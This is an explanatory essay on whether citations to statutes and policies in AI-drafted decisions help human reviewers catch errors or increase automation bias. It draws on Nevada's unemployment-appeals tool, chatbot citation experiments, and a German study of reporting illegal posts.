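# Do citations to rules help human reviewers catch AI errors, or deepen automation bias?

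## What a citation is supposed to do for a reviewer

Courts, clinics, benefits offices and online platforms use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft or recommend decisions that a person must then approve. Many of these systems cite the statute, clinical guideline or written policy behind an output. The usual argument for doing so is that a person who can see the rule can check the result. But research on automation has found that people tend to follow automated advice without looking further, and an official-looking reference may make them even less likely to check. Few experiments have tested directly whether citations to rules help reviewers catch AI errors or lead them to accept more of them.

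Unemployment appeals in Nevada show what the reviewer's job looks like. When someone challenges a decision on benefits, a state employee called an appeals referee hears the evidence and writes a ruling. The state's employment agency has paid Google to build a tool that compares the hearing transcript with state and federal law and drafts a ruling that cites the relevant sections. The referee must approve the draft. Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) described the tool as already in use, but The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the rollout, which was still weeks away in early 2026. In tests on old appeals, the tool at times referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not draw on all the documents. The agency's director said staff had fixed both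 problems.

In an invented appeal, a hotel fires a housekeeper after she misses three shifts. She testifies that she was in hospital and had called the front desk. The AI drafts a denial under section 612.385 of the Nevada Revised Statutes (NRS). That section, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 612.385. Discharge for misconduct*, makes a worker who loses a job for work-related misconduct ineligible for benefits until she has earned her weekly benefit amount in each of up to 15 weeks. The referee can approve or reject the draft.

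Officials rely heavily on that moment of review. The project's backers called human review fundamental to the design in an award entry published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers. Carl Stanfield, the agency's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that the AI can find law the referee has never seen, and that referees then "simply verify that that's the right law to use for this case". He allowed three to five minutes for the review, while an agency spokesperson later gave The Nevada Independent a figure of 10 to 30 minutes. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, relies on a similar step in WISeR, a trial in which companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments. CMS's *WISeR Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to confirm, for every refusal, that the request fails Medicare's coverage criteria.

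### Automation bias

A referee who signs a draft because the tool produced it, without going back to the statute or the testimony, shows automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. The idea comes from cockpit research by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. In *Automation Bias*, they and their colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They used the term for the errors people make when they treat the automation's prompts as a shortcut, a "heuristic replacement" for their own watchful searching and thinking.

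Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA, with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six real events, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of them on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted. Students followed 3.92 of these recommendations on average, and 23% followed all six.

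In the housekeeper's appeal, signing a wrongful denial would be an error of commission. If the AI had overlooked a hospital letter in the file, or a legal provision in her favour, and the referee never thought to look for it, that would be an error of omission. A citation gives little protection against errors of omission because it leads the reviewer only to the rule the AI used.

Overreliance means accepting incorrect AI output, whatever the reason. Automation bias is one cause, but a reviewer can also read everything carefully and still be fooled. Underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output.

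In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions do not prevent it. More recent evidence on AI is broadly consistent with this. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, including one in which radiologists read mammograms alongside AI scores. When the score was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Across the review, explanations often made a system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate, while greater effort at verification was associated with better decisions.

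Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Their participants, who included 124 police officers, took advice that matched what they already believed and resisted the rest. The review may have missed other such results, because Romeo and Conti searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance" and left out conference papers. A single study of 9,000 people also supplies nearly half of the review's participants. The forms of assistance the review lists range from bare recommendations to heatmaps and confidence scores, but none includes a citation to a rule.

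### What the reviewer sees, and what can be wrong with it

The draft in the housekeeper's case could contain three kinds of support, which studies and product descriptions often don't distinguish. "NRS 612.385" is a rule citation, which gives a norm, such as a statute, precedent, guideline or written policy, as the basis for the output. "Transcript, page 14, where the supervisor testifies to three missed shifts" is a record citation, which refers to or quotes the facts under review. A paragraph arguing that repeated absence amounts to disregard of the employer's interests is a rationale, in which the AI argues for its conclusion, with or without citations. Other fields have the same division. The medical students in David Lyell's prescribing experiment had an alert and a drug reference to compare with a patient's details, and reviewers in a Los Angeles court experiment had a statute to compare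 with the facts of a debt case.

Rule citations help most with the points a reviewer knows least about. A referee sat through the hearing, as Stanfield pointed out, and so has some independent knowledge of the facts, but no one has such knowledge of a provision they are seeing for the first time.

A rule citation can be fabricated, meaning that its source does not exist. For instance, an AI might cite a section number that appears nowhere in the Nevada statutes. A reviewer can catch this in about a minute, without legal judgement, by looking up the section in the official code rather than asking the same AI.

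A misgrounded citation leads to a real source that does not support the claim. Suppose the draft cites NRS 612.383 for the proposition that any misconduct at work bars a claim for benefits. The section exists, so the referee has to read it to catch the error. Public.Law's *NRS 612.383 Discharge for crimes in connection with employment* shows that the provision is much narrower. It covers assault, arson, sabotage, embezzlement and a few other offences, and it applies only where the worker has admitted the act or a court has convicted her.

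Reading a cited rule may not be enough to catch an error when the rule is real and correctly quoted but does not govern the case or lead to the stated result. The housekeeper's draft quotes NRS 612.385 word for word, and the hotel did fire her for absences it called misconduct. But Nevada's courts have held that disqualifying misconduct must involve an "element of wrongfulness". In a Washoe County case, which Our Nevada Judges published as *Order of Reversal and Remand*, an appellate court explained that a worker commits such misconduct by deliberately and without justification breaking or ignoring a reasonable company policy, or by showing substantial disregard for the employer's interests. The Nevada Supreme Court held in an opinion available on FindLaw that an employer may fire a worker for misconduct without the worker losing her claim to benefits. The passage the draft quotes does not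 include the word "wrongfulness", so a referee who carefully checked the citation would find the quotation accurate and could still sign a bad denial. To catch the error, the referee has to apply the rule, as the courts read it, to a woman who was in the hospital.

These differences fit a wider argument by Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, that an AI's explanation improves decisions only so far as it lets a person verify the answer. Of the 29 tests of explanations they tabulated, only five involved explanations that allowed verification, and those five were the only ones where people with explanations clearly outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. Their main example is a maze, where finding the way out is slow but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it runs through a wall. They then change the question to which of three exits is nearest. A correct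 path to one exit is no longer enough to verify the answer, because the person also needs the paths to the other two.

Looking up a fabricated citation is like solving the easy maze, and reading a misgrounded one mostly is too. Deciding whether NRS 612.385 is the right rule for the housekeeper is closer to the nearest-exit problem, because the referee has to weigh it against case law and provisions that the draft does not mention. Fok and Weld add that verifying an answer takes enough knowledge to recognise a right one, which referees may lack if the tool brings them law they have never seen, as Stanfield hopes it will.

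### Why a citation could work in either direction

Checking takes effort, and people economise on it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with the task against those of simply accepting the AI's answer. Reduced to one line, which simplifies their account, a reviewer checks when

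perceived chance of error × loss from an error > cost of checking.

They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted, and the path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong. The highlight made no difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid that was laborious to solve unaided. In later experiments, explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and a larger reward for correct answers also reduced it.

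On this account, a rule citation ought to help because it spares the reviewer a search through the statutes, and it saves the most effort when the law is unfamiliar. But Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately kept trust out of their experiment. They gave no accuracy figures, called the AI's answers "suggestions" and withheld feedback during the main task. So they tested the effect of the effort needed to check an answer, while holding the perceived chance of error as steady as they could.

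A citation may also affect how much a reviewer trusts the draft. Fok and Weld collect studies in which the mere presence of an explanation raised people's trust in the recommendation, in one case regardless of the explanation's quality. None of these studies isolates the effect of rule citations, but the finding probably extends to them, because a section number makes a draft look like the work of someone who has consulted the law.

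The two effects can work against each other, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a referee thinks one draft in ten is wrong and would spend an hour to avoid signing a wrong one. Checking a draft is then worth up to six minutes. Without a citation, the check takes five minutes, so the referee checks. A citation cuts the check to three minutes, but it also makes the draft look sounder, and the referee now puts the chance of error at one in 25. Checking is then worth only 2.4 minutes, so the referee signs without checking. The citation cut the checking time by 40% but the perceived chance of error by 60%. If the loss from signing a wrong draft stays the same, a citation encourages checking only if it cuts the time by a larger proportion than it cuts the perceived chance of error.

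The loss in the inequality is the loss the reviewer feels, but the housekeeper is the one who goes without benefits. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' own attempts to impose accountability had no significant effect. The finding may therefore be more useful for identifying careful pilots than for making others careful. Making checking easy may not be enough either. Skitka's students followed about two in three wrong directives even though the gauges that contradicted the aid were on the same screen, though a continuous tracking task was also competing for their attention.

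### The detection rate

The quantity that settles the matter is the error detection rate, D: the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects. It is the complement of overreliance as Vasconcelos and colleagues measure it, so 60% overreliance means D = 0.40. It splits into parts:

D = c·d1 + (1 − c)·d0

The checking rate, c, is the share of outputs for which the reviewer opens or reads the cited source (or, where the AI cites nothing, finds the rule unaided). The detection rate is d1 among outputs the reviewer checks and d0 among those the reviewer does not. d0 is rarely zero, since a referee can notice that a draft clashes with the testimony without opening any statute. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) similarly distinguishes attempting to verify an answer, which determines c, from succeeding, which determines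 d1.

The figures below are invented. They assume that a citation makes checking more effective, raising d1 from 0.7 to 0.8, but makes reviewers less alert when they don't check, lowering d0 from 0.3 to 0.2. The last column gives the share of final decisions that are right if the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer fixes every error they detect and never rejects a correct draft.

| Invented case | c | d1 | d0 | D | Final decisions right |
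|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 94.2% |
| Citations, more checking | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 95.0% |
| Citations, same checking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 93.8% |
| Citations, less checking | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 93.2% |

With citations, D equals 0.2 + 0.6c, which exceeds 0.42 only when c is above about 0.37. For citations to help here, reviewers have to check more often than before, to make up for the errors they used to notice without checking.

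The break-even point depends on the kind of error. For a fabricated citation, d1 should be close to 1, but it could be low for a misapplied rule, because the reviewer opens the source, finds the quotation accurate and is reassured. If d1 is 0.4 for misapplied rules, d0 is still 0.2, and reviewers without citations catch 42% of these errors, then citations do harm at every checking rate, since even a reviewer who opened every source would catch only 40%. An experiment that plants only fabricated citations could therefore find a benefit that does not carry over to misapplied rules.

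The formula uses the rate at which reviewers check wrong outputs, which will be higher than the overall checking rate if they open sources mainly when something looks odd. A gap between d1 and d0 also doesn't prove that checking caused the detection, because the reviewers who check may be more careful in general.

### Why accuracy and trust are poor substitutes

Organisations more often report overall accuracy, which reveals little about how many errors reviewers catch. In the table, the detection rate drops from 0.50 in the best case with citations to 0.32 in the worst, but the share of right decisions falls by less than two percentage points. Underreliance can hide even that small difference. A reviewer who catches half the errors but wrongly rejects 2% of the correct drafts is right 93.2% of the time, the same as a reviewer who catches 32% of the errors and rejects no correct drafts.

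The 90% in the example comes from Nevada's contract with Google, which required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten, according to The Nevada Independent. A referee who signed every draft from such a tool would be right 90% of the time and catch none of its errors. And if those workers were too ready to agree with the tool, they would have overstated its accuracy.

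In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events and students without it to 83.68, so the aid was a success by overall score. But most of the aided students' score came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. On the six events where it gave a wrong directive, they avoided the error about 35% of the time.

Her students' opinions of the aid would also have misled an evaluator. They put its reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%, yet they still followed most of its mistakes. People's recollections are no more reliable. The pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues were prone to "remember" seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of reliance. They argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI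 in the right cases, since someone may distrust a system and follow it anyway. Blanchard and colleagues also reject satisfaction and self-reported confidence as proxies, and suggest behavioural traces such as whether users consulted a source.

Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcome. They would judge the reviewer's strategy, asking whether the reviewer defers when the AI is more likely to be right. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, deferring is sensible even when the AI turns out to be wrong, and it seems unfair to call that overreliance. Their standard is fair for judging an individual reviewer. But a reviewer who always defers can meet it without catching any errors, and agencies put a person at the end of the process on the promise that they will catch some. Testing that promise requires planting known errors and reporting how many the reviewers catch,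 separately from how often they reject correct output.

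## Experiments with random, false and genuine citations

Most researchers who study AI citations have measured how much people trust an answer that comes with a link, which is easier than measuring how often they catch errors. Their participants are usually members of the public asking a chatbot factual questions, and the links lead to ordinary web pages, not to statutes or policies. Only one of the larger experiments also compared how often people accepted wrong answers with and without sources.

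### Trust in answers that carry a citation

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations. Others saw one or five numbered citations after the text, each showing a web address when they hovered over it. The researchers, not ChatGPT, supplied these addresses. They usually searched Google for the text of each answer and attached the top results, but for 87 participants they attached addresses left over from other people's questions, so those citations were random and misgrounded.

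Average trust was 7.73 without a citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase of about 0.4 points is modest, less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and trust was not significantly higher with five citations than with one.

Ding and colleagues write that the increase in trust held even for random citations, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, a relevant citation added 0.39 points to trast, while a random one added only 0.13. Given the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the 0.13 increase could easily be chance. The difference between relevant and random citations is also puzzling. Participants could tell them apart only by hovering, and they hovered over fewer than one in ten of the answers with citations, so irrelevance should have lowered trust very little on average. The groups may have contained different sorts of people. The analysis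 understates that risk because it treats one person's ten ratings as ten independent observations.

A numbered citation looks the same whatever source it links to. If readers who never hover over the number to see the source trust an answer more because it has a citation, they must do so as much for bad sources as for good ones.

Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral tested false links in a preregistered experiment on a sample representative of the US population. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that reference links significantly raised trust in AI search results, even when the links were incorrect or hallucinated. The links raised trust more among people with less education and those who did not work in technology, so the readers least able to judge a citation may be the most swayed by it. However, a statistically significant increase in a large sample can still be small.

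Other researchers have found little or no effect. In *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025), 66 self-described liberals and conservatives rated chatbot answers on divisive subjects such as gun laws and abortion. Citations made no significant difference to their trust, but they rated answers that matched their politics about half a point higher for competence on a seven-point scale than answers that challenged their politics. The sample may have been too small to detect an increase as small as the one Ding and colleagues measured, but citations may also have less effect on readers who have already made up their minds.

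*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The researchers wrote the answers and made half of them wrong. The wrong physics answer misstated Newton's second law, and the wrong medical answer gave five times the usual starting dose. Some participants also saw icons for the chatbot's sources, while others saw various signals of its confidence or no indicator.

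People who saw source icons did not rate the answer as significantly more accurate or trustworthy than people who saw no indicator. Across all conditions, participants were poor at spotting errors. They rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the small differences between indicators disappeared, and trust depended mainly on correctness.

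Participants in both studies saw screenshots, so they could not open the sources. Their ratings therefore reflect only the effect of a citation's appearance, which on this evidence is weak at most. A 17-year-old whom Warren and colleagues interviewed did suggest how appearance might influence a reader, saying that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

### Reliance on right and wrong answers

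These ratings don't measure whether a citation leads people to accept more wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI. The questions had two possible answers and were hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot got them right. One was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil.

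The researchers prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Each response was an answer alone, an answer with an explanation, an answer with clickable sources, or an answer with both. Every participant saw one right and one wrong response of each kind, so Theta was wrong on half of the questions. Participants could open the sources but not search the web, and nobody told them how accurate Theta was or whether their own answers were correct.

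The explanations were rationales, so the design separates the effect of a rationale from the effect of a citation, which few studies do. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources also increased agreement with right answers, though by less, and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong answer got the question right. Less agreement with wrong answers therefore means a higher detection rate, D.

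The researchers chose at random which responses included sources, so the improvement reflects the sources' overall effect. For these questions, the benefits of including sources outweighed any false reassurance they gave people who never clicked them.

Sources and explanations had opposite effects on whether participants accepted Theta's errors, but similar effects on participants' ratings. Both made people more confident in their own answers, raised their opinion of how well Theta had justified its response and left them less inclined to ask a follow-up question. An evaluator with only those ratings would have concluded that both features made Theta more persuasive. The higher trust in Ding and colleagues' experiment could therefore have come with more overreliance, less, or no change. They did not mark ChatGPT's answers as right or wrong, so it is impossible to tell which from their data.

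Some explanations did help people catch errors. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and participants accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Readers can spot a contradiction without opening a source, but a coherent but wrong explanation gives them no such clue.

In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues watched over video calls as 16 people used ChatGPT and thought aloud. Each person answered three questions, then went through them again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources. In the first round, ChatGPT's initial answer was wrong 13 times, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. They were slightly more confident in those wrong answers (6.15 on a seven-point scale) than in the right ones they accepted (5.97).

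Over both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant at first accepted its answer but then found the mistake by looking at the sources.

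Participants checked sources 30 times, and in four of those cases they still agreed with a wrong answer. The 30 checks include checks of right answers, where there was no error to catch, so it is better to compare the four misses with the seven errors that people caught after checking. That puts the detection rate among checked wrong answers, d1, at roughly 64%. The numbers are tiny, and some come from the same person facing the same question twice, so this is only a hint that checking a source can fail fairly often even on simple factual questions.

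The second round is also a reason for caution about adding sources. ChatGPT supplied them in 30 of 47 cases, up from 17 of 48 in the first round. Participants changed their final answer only three times, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. They named seeing and checking sources among their reasons for feeling more confident, and broken or disreputable links among their reasons for feeling less so. However, going over a question again may make people surer of their answer even without sources.

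### How often people check

A source can expose an error only if someone looks at it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how 12 undergraduates used the references in nine commercial chatbots. Like reviewers, the students had to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but they received no instructions about references. Rates of hovering and clicking stayed below 25% on every platform, and ChatGPT had the highest engagement. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often agreed with an answer without viewing its references, even on systems whose references were less accurate.

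Expressing uncertainty may prompt people to check sources more often. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, reports a pilot in which six people answered trivia questions with a chatbot that sometimes began with "I'm not sure". They opened the source more than twice as often when it did. The table compares these rates with those from the experiments above.

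| Study | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, 197 people shown citations | Hovering over a numeral | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, 12 students, ChatGPT only | Hovering over a reference | About 22% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, 12 students, ChatGPT only | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Sohn and colleagues, 6 people | Pressing "View Source" | 30%, or 70% after "I'm not sure" |
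| Kim and colleagues, 16 people thinking aloud | Checking a source during a video call | 64% (30 of 47) |

Among studies with more than six people, the highest checking rate comes from participants who narrated every step with a researcher on the call. People working unobserved checked far less. Even the 9.8% figure overstates checking, because hovering showed only a web address.

Survey results are more encouraging. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular AI users, and about 95% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, though this could include people who check only one answer in 20. Looking at the chatbot's own sources was among their most common methods. One interviewee said she would probably skip the sources when in a rush.

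Infrequent checking matters more when citations are unreliable. Aral and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which about 30% of the individual claims from even a leading system had no support in the sources it cited. They also cite a Pew Research Center analysis that found US users clicked on a traditional search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. Those figures don't include clicks on the summary's own references, but they fit the idea that a ready-made answer makes people less likely to look further.

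Whether checking citations changes people's trust is harder to establish. In Ding and colleagues' data, people who trusted an answer less were more likely to have hovered over its citations. Their abstract describes this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which could suggest that looking at a source makes people more sceptical. But their theory draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them, which implies that people check an answer because they already doubt it.

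Because participants chose when to hover and rated each answer only once, the data cannot separate these explanations. An odd-looking answer could also have prompted both a hover and a low rating, without either causing the other. Men, liberals and city dwellers hovered more than others, so the people who checked differed from those who did not. Ding and colleagues found no drop in ratings of later answers, even after people had hovered over a random link. Such a drop would be expected if a bad link had reduced people's trust in the chatbot. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to decide at random who opens the source, or collect ratings both before and after people open it.

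If doubt leads reviewers to check citations, rather than the other way around, then citations as a safeguard mostly help reviewers who were already suspicious. A reviewer who finds a wrong draft convincing would be reassured by the citation number and never open the source.

Checking citations can also lead people to reject correct answers. In Sohn and colleagues' pilot, participants adopted the chatbot's answer 58% of the time after opening a source that matched it, but only 16% of the time when the source was unrelated. The researchers had made half of the answers correct, and an answer can be correct even if its source is unrelated. With only six participants, the pilot is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a bad citation can produce underreliance. A referee makes the same mistake by rejecting a sound draft because it cites the wrong section, though correcting the citation would be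 reasonable.

### From chatbot users to professional reviewers

These low checking rates don't predict how often reviewers in courts or benefits offices would check citations. A referee has a duty to review the draft and signs the result, while Ouyang and Narechania's students had nothing at stake. But a referee may also see hundreds of drafts, and no participant in these experiments judged enough answers for checking to become a dull routine. To learn its checking rate, an agency would have to log how often its reviewers open the cited law.

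Expertise may keep professionals from trusting a claim just because it has a link. Li and Aral's finding about education gives some support to this idea, but a referee facing an unfamiliar provision has little expertise to draw on, and automation bias affects experts too.

The error rates also differ. Theta was wrong half the time, while Nevada's contract called for a tool that was right in nine cases out of ten. On the cost-benefit account of checking, someone who expects half the answers to be wrong has five times as much reason to check as someone who expects one in ten to be wrong. Kim and colleagues did not tell participants how accurate Theta was, but a few questionable answers could have made participants wary. A referee who has seen 40 sound drafts has good reason to be less careful, so sources might reduce overreliance less in an office than in the experiment.

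Reviewers may also have less chance to learn from their mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an always-correct assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the always-correct one. The experiments did not test citations, but they suggest that people struggle to judge an AI assistant from its arguments alone.

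Warren and colleagues found that the effect of source icons vanished once people learned the right answer, but referees in an appeals office may never learn it. A referee might hear of a wrongful denial if the worker takes the case further and a court reverses it, but not if the worker gives up. Any false confidence the citation created could then persist.

These experiments differ most from professional review in how much a reader can settle by checking the source. Anyone who opens a page of population figures can work out whether two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore a reasonable guide to misgrounded citations, but a much weaker one to misapplied rules like the one in the housekeeper's case. None of these experiments tested misapplied rules.

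## When the AI gives the wrong rule: illegal content and food assistance

Two experiments published in 2026 come closer to testing misapplied rules than the chatbot studies do. In Germany, members of the public reported illegal posts with help from an AI that sometimes named the wrong section of the criminal code. In California, caseworkers answered questions about food assistance with help from a simulated chatbot that sometimes got the rules wrong.

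### Choosing a law for an illegal post

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and people who report it have to explain why it is illegal. On Facebook's form for Germany, users choose from more than 20 legal provisions, including incitement to hatred (section 130 of the German Criminal Code) and public incitement to crime (section 111). Most users have no legal training to help them tell these two apart.

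In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) built a mock social network with a similar form and tested it on 450 people in Germany. Each participant saw 12 posts, ten harmless and two illegal. To report a post, they chose a provision, marked which elements of the offence were present, wrote their reasons and recommended an action such as removal. They could earn a bonus for choosing the right provision and explaining it well.

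A third of the participants had no AI help. For another third, the AI highlighted one provision and gave a short rationale for it. The rest saw the AI's arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. This last design follows a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who argues that AI should set out the evidence on each option and leave the choice to the person. Some researchers apply a similar idea when they show one-turn debates to people who rate AI answers.

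In both AI groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other. The wrong provision was always a real one, but it was either a near-miss (close in meaning to the right provision), overbroad (related but too general), or irrelevant. If a post incited hatred against refugees, for example, the AI might point to incitement to crime (a near-miss), defamation of religions (overbroad), or forgery of data (irrelevant). People in the arguments group saw the same wrong provision, backed by stronger arguments than the alternatives, so anyone who chose the provision with the strongest arguments would have made the same mistake as someone who accepted the highlighted suggestion.

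When the AI was wrong, 46.0% of people with a single suggestion chose the right provision, compared with 74.0% of people with arguments. The detection rate, D, may be somewhat higher in both groups, because anyone who rejected the AI's provision but picked another wrong one had still noticed a problem. When the AI was right, the figures were 86.7% with a single suggestion and 82.0% with arguments. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to show that the two designs do equally well.

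Near-misses did the most harm of the three kinds of error. The percentages below are approximate, calculated from the group sizes and the odds ratios that Sekwenz and colleagues give for each kind.

| Wrong provision | Example for a post inciting hatred | Right answers, single suggestion | Right answers, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss | Incitement to crime | About 23% | About 76% |
| Overbroad | Defamation of religions | About 44% | About 78% |
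| Irrelevant | Forgery of data | About 75% | About 70% |

People shown a single suggestion overcame most errors that cited irrelevant provisions, but fewer than one in four that cited near-misses. Showing arguments on both sides made a large difference for near-misses and overbroad provisions, but no detectable difference for irrelevant ones. Each percentage is based on only 44 to 54 people, but the pattern makes sense. People can see without a counterargument that a post about refugees is not data forgery. A near-miss fits many of the facts, so a rationale for it can be mostly true, and the reader has to know about the competing provision to see what is wrong.

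The referee in the housekeeper's appeal faces the same difficulty. Seeing the arguments for the other sections helped in Germany, but reading the cited section more closely would not have helped much in either situation.

### How far to trust the result

Each participant saw two illegal posts that were variants of the same case, so the same provision was right for both. A participant who got good advice on one and bad advice on the other saw the AI classify two very similar posts differently. Participants could not go back to compare the posts, but some must have remembered the first one. Reviewers who handle unrelated cases don't get that clue, so their detection rates may be lower than those in the study.

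The line between right and wrong answers was also less firm than it looks from the percentages. One of the test posts called on people to burn down offices the next day. The right answer was public incitement to crime, and breach of the peace by threatening offences counted as a near-miss, although a lawyer might see a case for both. The labels for wrong answers are loose too. Mistaking incitement to hatred for incitement to crime counts as a near-miss, but the reverse mistake counts as overbroad.

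The experiment also doesn't show why the arguments helped. Compared with the single suggestion, they removed the highlighted default, added reasons against the wrong provision and drew attention to alternatives. Any one of these changes might have accounted for most of the improvement. If removing the default did, an agency could get most of the benefit from a tool that lists several possible rules without arguing for any of them. That tool would be cheaper to build, and its output would be quicker to read.

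We also can't tell from the 46% figure whether the single suggestion did worse than no help at all. Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two AI groups and used the unaided group to compare written reasons.

An irrelevant suggestion such as "forgery of data" gives no clue about which law covers a post on refugees, so the 75% of people who answered correctly despite one may be a rough guide to how accurate people are without AI. If unaided accuracy was about 75%, a near-miss suggestion lowered it by around 50 percentage points, and showing a single suggestion would be worse than no AI once the AI was wrong more than about 29% of the time. But the 75% estimate could be too low, because some people may have followed even an irrelevant suggestion, or too high, because others probably learned the answer from the correct advice on the matching post.

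### The error rate at which the two designs tie

A single suggestion had a small lead when the AI was right, and arguments had a large lead when it was wrong. Which design gives more right answers overall therefore depends on how often the AI errs. If e is the AI's error rate, the share of right answers is

- with a single suggestion: 0.867(1 − e) + 0.460e
- with arguments: 0.820(1 − e) + 0.740e

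The two are equal when 0.047(1 − e) = 0.280e, which puts the AI's error rate, e, at about 14%. Below that rate, the single suggestion leads to more right answers. At the 10% error rate in Nevada's contract, a single suggestion would lead to 82.6% right answers and arguments to 81.2%.

That tie point is a rough estimate. It depends heavily on the 4.7-point gap when the AI was right, and sampling error in that gap alone could put the tie anywhere from zero to about 30%. It also depends on the mix of errors, falling to about 8% if every error were a near-miss and disappearing if every error were an irrelevant rule, because the single suggestion would then stay ahead throughout. As language models improve, obviously irrelevant rules will probably become rarer faster than plausible ones, which favours arguments even as the total number of errors shrinks.

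People can also be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes. If an AI were wrong about 100 of 1,000 posts, people given a single suggestion would fail to correct 54 of its errors and would choose the wrong provision for 120 posts that it had got right. People given arguments would leave only 26 errors uncorrected but would choose the wrong provision for 162 posts that the AI had got right. An office that uses human reviewers specifically to catch the AI's mistakes might prefer the arguments, despite 14 more wrong answers in total.

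The extra deliberation also takes time. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments and 204 with a single suggestion. Half a minute matters little to someone reporting one post, but it would be a noticeable share of the time for a referee with only a few minutes per draft, and a hurried referee might skip the arguments. The participants in Germany, by contrast, had only two illegal posts to deal with and a bonus for getting them right.

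### Reasons and removals

Choosing a better provision did not lead people to explain their choice better. Two trained coders rated the written reasons from 1 to 5 on four scales, including legal completeness and depth of reasoning. The three groups did not differ reliably on any scale, and the largest gap was 0.17 points.

According to the paper's abstract, a single suggestion "can degrade" people's reasons compared with no help, but the detailed results do not support this. The unaided group scored slightly lower than the single-suggestion group on all four scales, though the differences could be due to chance. Every participant had to mark the elements of the offence before writing, and this shared guidance may have reduced the differences between the three groups.

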